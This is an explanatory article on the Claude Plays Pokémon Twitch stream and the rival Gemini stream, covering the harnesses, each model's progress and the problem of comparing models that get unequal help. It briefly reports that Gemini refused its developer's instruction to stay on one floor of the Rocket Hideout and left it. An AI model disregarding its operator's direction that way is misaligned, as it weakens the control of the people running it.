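# Claude Plays Pokémon: the stream, its viewers and its use as a test of AI agents

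## What the stream is and how Claude plays

Claude Plays Pokémon is a channel on the live-video site Twitch where Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, tries to finish the Game Boy game Pokémon Red. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, built the project and opened it to the public on 25 February 2025. He has since restarted the game with newer versions of Claude. Viewers watch the game and, in a window beside it, the text Claude writes while deciding what to do. Claude first finished the game in May 2026.

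### The game and an earlier experiment

Pokémon Red is a 1996 game made for children. The player steers a young trainer around a map seen from above, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, and the number of badges roughly marks progress. Mazes such as Viridian Forest and the cave of Mt. Moon lie between the towns. To pass many barriers, the player must first find the right item or move somewhere else. Cut removes certain small trees, Surf carries the player over water, and Strength moves boulders. These chains can be long. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026) describes how the player gets Strength by finding a set of gold teeth in a park called the Safari Zone and trading them to its warden. The player needs Strength to get through Victory Road, a cave of boulder puzzles near the end.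 The player then faces the Elite Four, a series of battles against the strongest trainers, and a last fight with the player's rival.

A person needs about 26 hours to do all this, according to the figure Julian Bradshaw used in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He conceded to a commenter that the figure is skewed towards people who play a lot of games. The game suits a slow player because it has no time limit and a lost battle only sends the trainer back to the last healing station.

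Pokémon had unusual players before Claude. In 2014, a stream called Twitch Plays Pokémon let anyone help control the game by typing button names into the chat. It drew 1.16 million participants, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, and partly inspired Hershey's project. A pet fish and the digits of pi have also been used to control the game. Unlike these players, Claude explained each move in writing.

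### From side project to public stream

At Anthropic, Hershey helps customers build agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own. In June 2024 he wanted a project that would let him experiment with building one himself. A colleague had made a small attempt to connect Claude to Pokémon, and Hershey took up the idea. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview from the stream's first days, he recalled choosing it because it looked like the most fun. He tried some published agent designs, then wrote his own because he learns best by building.

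The early models made little progress. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, left the house and wandered. The upgraded 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 got as far as choosing its first Pokémon. Hershey posted clips to an internal Slack channel and joked that he had become Claude's social media manager. He considered going public with the October model but decided there was too little to show, perhaps twelve hours' worth. He changed his mind with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat gym leaders. It also kept the colleagues who were following along in suspense, because it would do something stupid for hours and then solve the problem.

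Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and its post *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) included a chart plotting milestones in Pokémon against the number of actions Claude had taken. The older Sonnets stalled near the start of the game, while 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges. According to Bradshaw, this took about 35,000 actions, or some 140 hours of play. The stream opened on 25 February with a new game. Futurism (2025) reported that it earned three badges almost at once, but those appear to belong to Anthropic's earlier test.

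The stream looks most like a passion project that Anthropic adopted once it had something to show. The project had been running for eight months by the time of the launch. At first, most of the company paid no attention to it, and there was no plan to show it to anyone. Anthropic then put the chart in its launch material and boasted of the badges on X, and Dianne Na Penn, who led research for the product team, joined Hershey to talk about the game with The Information. In April 2025, Hershey told Engadget that he had no long-term strategy for the stream and did not know how useful it would remain as an internal test.

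His stated purpose was to understand how Claude copes when it "needs to work over a very long period of time". Most tests of language models grade the answer to a single question. They measure little of a model's ability at long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps over hours, days or weeks. Na Penn compared these tests to judging how smart someone is from an SAT score. Long-horizon work is hard to grade, but progress in Pokémon is fairly easy to judge, for example by checking whether the model has beaten a gym leader after ten hours.

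The stream is used to test Claude, not to train it, although Gutelle reported the opposite in *Anthropic is training its AI by having it play Pokemon on Twitch*. Hershey said that nobody had trained Claude on the game and that he meant to keep it that way, because he wanted to watch the model deal with something unfamiliar. The game is not entirely unfamiliar, since Claude has read about Pokémon and can name the gym leaders in order.

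### One step of the loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It can't press buttons itself or remember anything outside its input. Software called the harness therefore shows Claude the game, gives it tools and memory, and turns its decisions into button presses. Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the harness. Claude plays in steps, which some sources call actions or reasoning steps, and each step follows the same order.

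First the harness takes a screenshot and lays a grid of coordinates over it, marking the squares where the character can stand. It also reads the character's location, badges, money, items and each Pokémon's health from the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates a Game Boy, and adds them as text. Claude is bad at reading pixel art, and the text makes it less likely that a misread picture will throw it off. Claude then writes out its reasoning, in anything from a sentence or two to several paragraphs, and ends with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the harness can carry out. The harness presses the buttons and sends back a new screenshot, and the next step begins. Hershey also published a stripped-down version for other programmers, *Claude Plays Pokemon*, which runs on the same cycle.

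Claude perceives nothing between screenshots. It doesn't see the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a tree, so it has to work out from the next screenshot that he didn't move.

At launch Claude had three tools. One pressed buttons, one edited its notes, and the third, the navigator, had the harness walk the character to a square Claude named on the screen. Hershey added the navigator because Claude had trouble relating its position to its destination, even with both in view. It works only for squares on the current screen, which is ten squares wide and nine high. In a larger maze, Claude still has to decide which way to head. A commenter on Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) pointed out that this leaves Claude with the hardest part, such as going around a wall instead of straight toward it.

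Engadget reported an example in which Claude was heading for square (24,24) when a wild Zubat, a bat common in the game's caves, attacked. The next screenshot showed the battle instead of the cave. Claude wrote that it had met a Zubat on the way there and that its strategy was to flee such fights to save its resources. Then it pressed one button. Escaping takes several presses, which a child gets through in three seconds without thinking: one to dismiss the opening message, more to move the cursor to "RUN" and confirm, and another to dismiss the message that the escape worked. If Claude presses them one at a time, each brings a new screenshot and a new paragraph of reasoning. When the cave reappears, Claude has to recall where it was going and call the navigator again.

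Each step is quick. When Hershey checked the counter about three days into the stream, it stood at 16,884, or about one step every fifteen seconds. The stream seemed slow to viewers because Claude needed so many steps.

### Notes, summaries and a critic

Those 16,884 steps also produced roughly as many screenshots, far more than fits into Claude's context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account. In the launch version, Claude wrote a summary of what had happened after every thirty steps, the harness deleted the exchange itself, and play continued from the summary. Running from one Zubat could use up a good part of those thirty steps. Hershey likened the repeated compression to an accordion.

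Summaries alone aren't enough for a game that lasts weeks, because if Claude tried to keep every useful fact in them, they would fill the space they were supposed to free. So the harness also kept a set of notes, which Hershey called the knowledge base. The notes stayed in the prompt, the text the model receives at every step, so they survived each round of summarizing. Claude alone decided what to put in them, such as facts about the game (electric attacks work well on water Pokémon), routes or plans. In the Zubat episode, the destination could stay in the recent exchange, but a policy of running from bats had to be in a summary or in the notes to last beyond the next thirty steps. Hershey said he was not sure this was the best way to manage memory.

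Claude treats its notes as true, so a false one could spoil days of play, though a good one let it repeat a difficult route competently. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) likens it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can form no new memories and lives by written reminders. Deleting notes was just as risky. During the stream's third attempt from a fresh start, Claude lost a battle in Mt. Moon and woke up at a healing station outside. It wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave, so it deleted its notes on the route.

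To catch this sort of error, Hershey added a second instance of the model, known as Critic Claude. It periodically reviewed the player's notes and recent behaviour and pointed out entries that were out of date or contradicted each other. It had its own instructions, which targeted common mistakes. Because the critic was also Claude and knew the game no better, it could notice that two notes disagreed but would have had a harder time telling which one was true.

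### Why Hershey did not script a route

Hershey could have written out a route for Claude to follow if the aim had been to finish the game. He chose not to because that would have tested only whether Claude can follow rigid instructions. He told Engadget that "Claude is pretty good at that," which everyone at Anthropic already knew.

A win by such means would not have been news either. Commenters under Bradshaw's comparison with Gemini recalled a speedrunning program that finished the game in under two hours in 2017, and Bradshaw noted that a small neural network trained on Pokémon Red by trial and error beat the game in February 2025. A win is interesting only if the player is a general model that wasn't built to play the game, and every piece of help makes the win less interesting. Hershey said he had tried not to "hyper engineer" the harness and wanted to stay close to the extreme where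 a model gets no preparation and learns everything itself.

He stopped short of that. He described the navigator as the only real simplification, which understates the help Claude gets, since no human player receives exact coordinates and a map of walkable squares with every picture. The defence of these aids is that they make up for Claude's poor vision and leave the decisions to Claude. That is mostly true, although the game is full of mazes, so seeing where the walls are is a fair part of playing it.

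### How the harness changed

The harness has had parts both added and removed over time. Even before the stream, Hershey usually deleted things from it when a new model came out. He had filled the prompt with what he called band-aids, warnings against particular stupid mistakes, and found that a better model played better without them.

In March 2025, after the second run, Claude got a new memory system with separate text files for short-term and long-term notes, which it could edit, store and archive. Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought this improved Claude's navigation and left poor planning as the more visible fault.

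The next well-documented round of changes came with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Levine posted an excerpt from the project's change log on LessWrong. The navigator could now handle Surf, which Claude had become able to reach. It also stopped routing the character over spin tiles, floor arrows that send him sliding across the room. The harness now waited for him to stop moving before taking the next screenshot. Hershey also removed a batch of tailored prompts. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, the spin-tile changes made the Team Rocket Hideout, a notorious maze, easier but not trivial.

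By the time Opus 4.7 took over in 2026, Critic Claude was gone, along with much of the general advice and the hints that had helped Claude interpret the pictures. Hershey had also loosened limits on note files and button presses that had once helped Claude avoid mistakes. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), a post that Bradshaw edited for a friend, describes two new tools that Opus 4.7 received. One lets Claude zoom in on part of the screen, which adds no information but tends to help models notice more detail. Hershey probably added it for the floor switches in Victory Road, which the two previous models had struggled with, but Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming. The other tool stores screenshots. Claude once walked past a Pokémon Center, the game's healing station, because it mistook the building for a shop, and a stored screenshot later helped it correct the mistake.

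Opus 4.7 could also queue longer sequences of buttons in one step, including repeated presses of the A button in menus and conversations, and this less noticeable change may have mattered more. Running from a Zubat, for example, now took fewer steps and used less of the context window. One commenter who had followed the run considered the change more important than the zoom tool. Another warned that it makes step counts hard to compare across models, and suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than its predecessor to make the same progress. Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness, so it is partly guesswork how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the harness.

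Anthropic has since tried a different game with almost none of this help. According to its launch page for Claude Fable 5, as quoted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), the model finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or facts from the game's memory.

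## How far each Claude model got

Claude took fifteen months and several models to finish Pokémon Red on the stream. The table lists each model that got further than any before it, plus Opus 4.6, which matched its predecessor much faster. The step counts are only roughly comparable because Hershey changed how much Claude could do in one step.

| Model | Furthest point | Badges | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
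| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third gym, in Vermilion City | 3 | About 61,000 to the third badge |
| Claude Opus 4 | Celadon City | 3 | 52,279 to Lavender Town, the stop before Celadon |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | 8 | About 230,000, still stuck |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | 8 | About 30,000 to get there |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of the game | 8 | No reliable total |

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

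The first public run was little more than a trial. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned two badges but took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and trainers. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes it walking in loops, trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten and searching solid walls for exits. It also kept choosing a dead end over the correct route because the dead end was closer.

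That run ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill before the story could go on. It walked in circles, went into the same buildings again and complained that the game might be broken. Hershey gave up on the run at 35,000 actions.

In the third run Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon again. According to Engadget, it got out by letting all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which took it back to the healing station on the side where it had come in. Claude mistook this for a successful escape when it deleted its notes. Later it spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, where the way out leads through a house and down a path. When it finally got through the house, it jumped off a ledge and landed back in the city, GamesRadar+ reported in *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well*.

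Some step counts survive in *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a page on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. According to the page, 3.7 Sonnet left Mt. Moon at step 21,496, beat the third gym leader at around step 61,000 and was still playing at around step 100,000. The page assigns these counts to the second run, but they go far beyond 35,000 actions, so they probably belong to the third.

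In Anthropic's own test before the launch, the same model had earned its third badge within about 35,000 actions. The public run took almost twice as long. Hershey had changed the memory system in between, but a gap this large also suggests that the result of a single run depends heavily on luck.

### Four more models and no fourth badge

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model could play Pokémon for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But 3.7 Sonnet had been playing for weeks by then, so the figures presumably refer to how long each model stuck to a coherent plan. Anthropic also praised the notes Opus 4 wrote, including a "Navigation Guide", but didn't say how many badges the model had won. When a Wired reporter asked, Hershey said it had won three, the same number as 3.7 Sonnet.

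Opus 4 did get further across the map. *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* records it entering Rock Tunnel, a dark cave that no earlier run had reached, at about step 38,000. It took more than 50 hours to get through, reached Lavender Town at step 52,279 and went on to Celadon City. There it faced two obstacles, the gym of the fourth leader, Erika, and the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze of floor arrows under the city. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story, although the later models reached their sticking points sooner. Claude's best badge count did not rise between February and November 2025, but it did reach new parts of the map, so the common summary that it made no progress in that period is slightly unfair.

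Critic Claude sometimes made things worse. At one point Opus 4 needed a Pokémon that could learn Cut and was fighting a wild Oddish, which can. The critic told it that Oddish can't learn the move and recommended a Farfetch'd. To get one, Claude had to catch a Spearow and trade it.

Hershey also noticed that Opus 4's reasoning showed more distress than its predecessors'. The model kept better track of events, so it could recognize when it had spent a hundred steps on one problem, though this did not yet help it get unstuck. Hershey found that he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong.

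### Opus 4.5 gets through the middle of the game

Claude Opus 4.5 took over in November 2025 and played the early game with apparent ease, getting through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. It then reached Erika's gym, which is behind a tree that the player has to remove with Cut.

Claude knew that Cut had something to do with getting into the building, but it spent four days and about 8,000 steps circling the top of it, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. The tree it needed to cut was in plain view, but Claude was looking for an open path and walked past it, sometimes noticing it minutes later on the way back. Eventually it left to do the Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost at once.

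Claude spent about 9,000 of those steps at a single spot in the Hideout. It was trying to reach an elevator it had located to the right, but the route began with two arrows on the left. It stood beside the arrows dozens of times but noticed them on fewer than five of those occasions. It also saw elevators that weren't there, and once mistook a gray wall for one.

Opus 4.5 next got stuck in Silph Co., an office tower where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The model had been treating items on the ground as worthless. On the rare occasions when it saw the key, it usually mistook it for an unimportant character, even though the harness put a small text label on such objects. It searched the tower repeatedly for weeks, taking just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. Then on one visit it picked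 up the key, for no reason that viewers could see.

It got through the Safari Zone in about 8,000 steps, helped by a disciplined search and good notes. It collected Surf but left behind the gold teeth, which it needed for Strength. Many weeks later it had to go back for them, and it used its notes to get there quickly.

The mansion on Cinnabar Island came in between. Its switches open some barriers and close others. Claude could not work out which switch did what, and it kept writing wrong conclusions into its notes and relying on them. The mansion took 112,000 steps, close to half the run. Claude went on to win all eight badges and reach Victory Road, where the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. It was still there at step 230,000, apparently unable to see the switches, when Anthropic released the next model and Hershey restarted the game.

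### Opus 4.6 and the switches in Victory Road

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than its predecessor needed, and then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by trying every square the boulder could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for that, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

A viewer who followed the run closely disagreed with the usual explanation, poor vision. According to this viewer, Opus 4.6 could see that one tile looked different from the rest, and now and then it guessed correctly what the tile was. More often it mistook the tile for an item or dismissed it as floor decoration. It rarely looked for the target before it started pushing boulders. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the following puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

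This account fits the rest of the record better, because Opus 4.5 could see Erika's tree when it wasn't looking for something else. Vision was the bottleneck in both runs, but a sharper picture fixes only Claude's misreading of pixel art. Claude also ignored things it had read correctly when they didn't match what it expected to find.

Claude also tended to use Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, when it became confused in Victory Road. This reset the puzzles and undid hours of work.

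### Why Opus 4.7 finished the game

Claude Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road and won the game in May 2026. It needed a couple of attempts at the last battles. After losing a close match to the rival, it went back to buy healing items and used one in the rematch to revive a fainted Pokémon.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post scoring its author's forecasts, puts Opus 4.7's winning run at about 112,000 steps over several months. This is probably a mix-up, because Opus 4.5 spent the same number of steps in the Cinnabar mansion, and Opus 4.7 was only about a month old when it won.

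Neither of the new tools, one for zooming in and one for storing screenshots, seems to have been decisive in Opus 4.7's win. The model needed the zoom to tell which way the arrows in the Rocket Hideout pointed, but not to see the switches. The stored screenshots helped occasionally. Opus 4.7 also had less help in some ways than earlier models, since the critic and many of the hints were gone.

Luck is harder to rule out. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, its party was already full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag, so it finished Victory Road without being able to dig its way out. One viewer thought Dig would have slowed this run but not ended it, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the boulder puzzles and efficiently re-solved each one several times, even when it didn't need to. That seems right, but Opus 4.6 did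 have Dig, and nobody knows how it would have done without it.

The longer button sequences make the comparison even less reliable. They left more of the context window free for the puzzles, and they make Opus 4.7's play look better by step count than it was. Older models would not necessarily have benefited from longer sequences, since they might have made more mistakes at once.

There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on the game, though some readers wondered whether it had. The company had more reason to do so a year earlier, when rival models were overtaking Claude. The improvement was also gradual. Opus 4.7 still spent nearly a day on one boulder, although its notes and screenshots both showed that the switch was to the left.

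Most likely, the model made the win possible, and luck and the harness made it quicker. The previous two models had stopped at the switches, but this one could see them and take useful notes about them. It was only slightly better than Opus 4.6, but the improvement happened to help with the last obstacle.

### What improved and what did not

Early in 2025 Claude had trouble telling doors, trees and people apart, and sometimes picked the wrong first Pokémon by accident. Opus 4.5 recognised important buildings as soon as they appeared. Opus 4.7 also understood that trainers start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight, and it avoided them. Earlier models had treated these fights as random events. Opus 4.7 still made strange mistakes, such as taking a locked door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it had a key but couldn't find the door to use it on.

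The models' notes improved at least as much. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes Anthropic's comparison of the files two models had written after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

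Claude also became quicker to give up on something that wasn't working. *On getting unstuck* (2026), a LessWrong essay, reports that one Claude grew so frustrated that it wrote a formal letter asking for the game to be reset. Opus 4.7 was more likely to go and do something else. This helped within a puzzle, because it tried new tactics, but often wasted time between puzzles, because it would leave a dungeon it could finish and walk across the map to another. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. Claude doesn't need the light as a human player does, because the harness marks the walkable squares.

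Planning ahead improved least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could train its Pokémon or travel, but it could not train along the way. Opus 4.5 still focused on the nearest goal, most clearly when it walked past the gold teeth even though it had already mentioned Strength and knew about the trade. Opus 4.7 stocked up on healing items for the final battles, but only after losing one. Better notes made up for much of this weakness, because forgetting something matters less when a model can find its way back.

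### FireRed and the memorised walkthrough

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. The company said earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even with extra tools. Planned Obsolescence puts the run at about 50 hours, roughly twice what a person needs for the original game. Anthropic showed a time-lapse video but did not publish the harness, the step count or the number of attempts.

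Once the maps and navigation aids were gone, no one could attribute the model's progress to the harness reading the screen for it. The remaining question was contamination, or how much the model already knew about the game from walkthroughs in its training data.

To check the claim, Hu built a harness of about 800 lines. At each turn Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game kept running while the model processed each turn. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and told the model not to rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the run reached its limit of 2,000 turns.

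Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to go to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to the professor. The game had mentioned none of this, and the shop clerk didn't hand over the parcel until 141 turns later. The screen showed names only in Chinese, but the model wrote them in English, including "Viridian" 304 times. Hu concluded that the model was finding its way largely from memory and using vision for the individual steps.

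Instructing Fable 5 to ignore its memory made little difference, and probably couldn't have. A model needs its knowledge of games to recognise a health bar, and it can use the same knowledge to predict what happens next. But Fable 5 did check its expectations against the screen before acting on them.

For comparison, Hu gave the model Pokémon Crystal, a later game set in a different region. The model knew the general goals but failed three times to cross the first road, over 763 turns. Hu takes this as a sign that its skill depends on how well it remembers the map. The evidence is thin because it comes from one road, where the model had trouble with a line of ledges, and that road may be harder than its counterpart in FireRed. Crystal is also a famous game with plenty of walkthroughs, and models from Google and OpenAI have finished it with more help.

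The main reply to the charge of contamination is that earlier Claude models were trained on the walkthroughs too. Opus 4.5 knew it needed Cut to reach Erika and still tried to get in through the roof. Later models could even recall which floor of Silph Co. holds the key. Sometimes their memories misled them. Models tend to miss the healing station in Cerulean City because its roof is blue, and later Pokémon games give those buildings red roofs.

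So memory can't easily explain why one Claude got further than another. Remembering the plot helps a model work out where to go next, and a single fact, such as the tree that blocks the way out of Cerulean City, can save days. But it is little help with the boulders, barriers and floor arrows that held Claude up for months. Hu's run ended before most of those, in the part of the game where remembering the story helps most.

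Contamination makes a win weaker evidence of how the model would do at games it has never read about. Anthropic offers some evidence from Slay the Spire, a card game with no route to memorise because it shuffles its map and rewards every time. Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8, although it will have read plenty of strategy advice about that game too. Hu proposes testing models on a version of Pokémon with a rearranged map, where a model that headed north for Viridian City from memory would get lost.

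## Gemini Plays Pokémon and the problem of unequal tools

In March 2025, about a month after Claude's stream opened, the software engineer Joel Zhang started a rival called Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang had no affiliation with Google, which makes the Gemini models. Claude's stream had inspired him, but he thought its harness had many shortcomings, and he wanted to see how far Gemini 2.5 Pro could get with the right tools. He chose Pokémon Blue because it was the first Pokémon game he had played and because Claude was already playing Red, which is almost identical.

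Gemini soon overtook Claude, and a post on X pointing this out went viral in April. According to Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI is being trained by playing Pokemon*, Google's head of AI products shared the stream and called it "lots of fun to watch". Logan Kilpatrick, product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". When Bradshaw compared the two streams that month, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game after about 68,000 steps as Claude was after about 215,000. He still concluded in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that nobody could tell which model was better, because they used different harnesses.

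By late April Claude was back in Mt. Moon after a restart, while Gemini had reached Victory Road, according to TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokemon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*. Gemini finished the game on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude did. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined the celebrations.

Zhang never presented Gemini's win as a victory over Claude. On the stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asked viewers not to consider it "a benchmark for how well an LLM can play Pokémon", because the two models had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

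### What each model had to work with

Zhang's harness had the same basic parts as Claude's: screenshots with a grid, facts from the game's memory, summaries and a critic. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) describes Zhang's harness, which otherwise differed a good deal from Claude's.

| Part of the harness | Claude, spring 2025 | Gemini, by the end of its first run |
|---|---|---|
| Squares on the screen | Marked as walkable or not | Also labelled by type, such as water, grass, spin tile or a tree that Cut removes |
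| Ground beyond the screen | Only what Claude wrote in its notes | A text minimap of everything explored |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a square on the current screen | A second Gemini that plans routes across a whole explored map |
| Boulder puzzles | No special help | A second Gemini with instructions for these puzzles |
| Long-term memory | Notes that Claude wrote itself | Summaries of summaries and a list of goals |

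The minimap probably made the biggest difference. Once Gemini had seen a square, the harness kept it on the map with its type and the number of times the character had stood there. The prompt told Gemini to explore, so blank patches on the map hinted at where to go next. The effect was obvious after the win, when Zhang left the game running and Gemini wandered back into Mt. Moon and got lost, apparently because it had already filled in the map and had no blank patches to lead it towards the exit. This account comes from a discussion under *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, one of a series of short posts by Bradshaw.

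The labels also helped Gemini, because they identified trees in text. Opus 4.5 would later lose four days at Erika's gym because it overlooked a tree.

It is less clear which model had better help with routes. Claude's navigator is ordinary software and doesn't make mistakes. Gemini's pathfinder was a language model that worked out routes by reasoning, for example by simulating a search outward from the starting square to the goal. It often found paths of up to 50 moves, and once or twice found paths of about 150. Bradshaw thought Claude's tool was arguably better. A commenter disagreed, because Gemini could cross a maze it had already explored in a turn or two, while Claude might take all day and forget why it had gone in. The commenter was probably right, since the mazes that held Claude up were bigger than one screen. Zhang did at least bar Gemini from using the pathfinder to enter unexplored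 areas.

Because Gemini had all this text, it played about as well when Zhang removed the screenshots for one stretch of the game.

He also kept building the harness while Gemini played. He added the pathfinder on 14 April, when Gemini could not get through the floor arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout, and Gemini then solved the maze. He added the boulder specialist in Victory Road, after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles by itself and was progressing slowly on the others. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, he also limited Gemini's use of escape items and corrected glitches.

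Zhang denied that this was cheating. He said he had given only one specific hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain guard twice to get a key, and he blamed the need for it on a bug in the original game. Bradshaw describes something close to a second hint, when Zhang told Gemini to stay on one floor of the Hideout and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor. Zhang also argued that Hershey had made similar refinements before his stream began, when no one could see them. This is true, but Claude had never got past the third gym at that point, so Hershey could not have been fitting his harness to the puzzles that came later.

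### Helping the model or testing the harness

Zhang defended the minimap by saying that people build a map in their heads as they play and that language models could not yet do this. A similar argument applies to the labels. Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games, said in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first challenge in a game is understanding what the pixels mean. If the aim is to test whether a model can plan and keep to a goal for weeks, it makes little sense to let it fail because it can't recognise a staircase.

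A commenter on Bradshaw's post about the win thought Zhang's interventions reflected real use, because companies that use AI normally have developers who notice where it trips up and add special handling. The same dispute has come up over ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its makers chose a plain harness to expose the models' shortcomings and make comparisons fairer. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers instead tune their harnesses to each model.

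If a model gets enough help, its result depends mostly on the engineer. Bradshaw argued that Pokémon would be a good test only if models could manage it mostly on their own. He didn't say exactly how much help is too much, and that is hard to decide. A minimap stores what the model has already seen, so it mainly replaces memory. The boulder specialist started out with a description of how the puzzles work, which a player normally has to discover, so it replaced some of the reasoning. But Gemini still had to find the solution, and it had also written most of the specialist's prompt.

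Zhang's win is good evidence of what a model could do in 2025 with a capable engineer's help. Claude never got the same help, so the win is poor evidence that Gemini was the better model. Opus 4 had only three badges after about 380 hours, and Bradshaw thought it could very likely have finished the game with a harness like Gemini's.

The model did matter, though. The Gemini Team compared 2.5 Pro with the smaller 2.5 Flash in Zhang's harness. Flash fell well behind and often failed to find even fairly simple routes.

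### Why neither steps nor hours rank the models

Zhang began a second run with the finished harness and restarted it on 22 May 2025 so that viewers could watch it alongside Claude Opus 4. This time he did not intervene, and Gemini finished in half the time. OpenAI's models completed games on another stream, GPT Plays Pokémon, with their own harness. The last column of the table gives the hours divided by the steps.

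| Run | Game | Steps | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | About 106,500 | 813 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 36,801 | 406.5 | 40 |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | About 388 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | 41 |

Gemini's second run took 65% fewer steps than its first but only 50% fewer hours, because the average step took nearly 50% longer. The actual drop in steps may be slightly larger, since the step counter was not running for roughly the first 48 hours of the stream.

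The cause of the improvement is unclear. The second run used a newer version of the model and had every tool from the start, and Zhang had also told Gemini to play like a complete newcomer. In the first run, Gemini had spent many hours looking for Tea, a drink that a guard demands in the remakes but that does not exist in Blue. The new prompt seems to have prevented some mistakes of this kind, although the Gemini Team suspected that it also kept the model from using what it remembered correctly. Gemini needed 5 attempts at the Safari Zone instead of 17, but it needed 7 to win the final battles because its Pokémon were weaker this time.

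Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. o3 took half as many steps as Gemini's second run but was less than 5% faster by the clock. As with Opus 4.7, the count depends on how many button presses the harness allows in a step. The Gemini Team itself warned about this. When GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025, TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* wrongly treated the steps as a measure of time and also as the character's footsteps.

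GPT-5.1 then needed more steps for Crystal than GPT-5 had for Red, but Crystal is a longer game with sixteen badges, so the higher count doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Measuring in hours avoids the problem of what counts as a step, but the time depends on how quickly a company's servers respond and how long the model reasons before it acts. Flash took each step much faster than 2.5 Pro but still reached the milestones later.

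### Attempts at a fairer comparison

The obvious remedy is to run the models in the same harness. An anonymous friend of Bradshaw's tried this in April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and described the results in *Research Notes*. The friend started from Hershey's stripped-down code and added coordinates, coloured squares for walkable ground, labels the model could place on the map and a critic.

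With similar tools, most of Gemini's lead disappeared. All three models usually failed to identify the stairs in the bedroom where the game begins, and typically wandered for 50 to 70 steps before finding them. Gemini was somewhat better than Claude at reading the screen, while Claude was quicker to recognise that its earlier statements were wrong. o3 played some of the most impressive stretches, once walking straight to the stairs, but it also persisted longest in its mistakes. It spent 800 steps and about $100 treating something else as a Pokémon Center.

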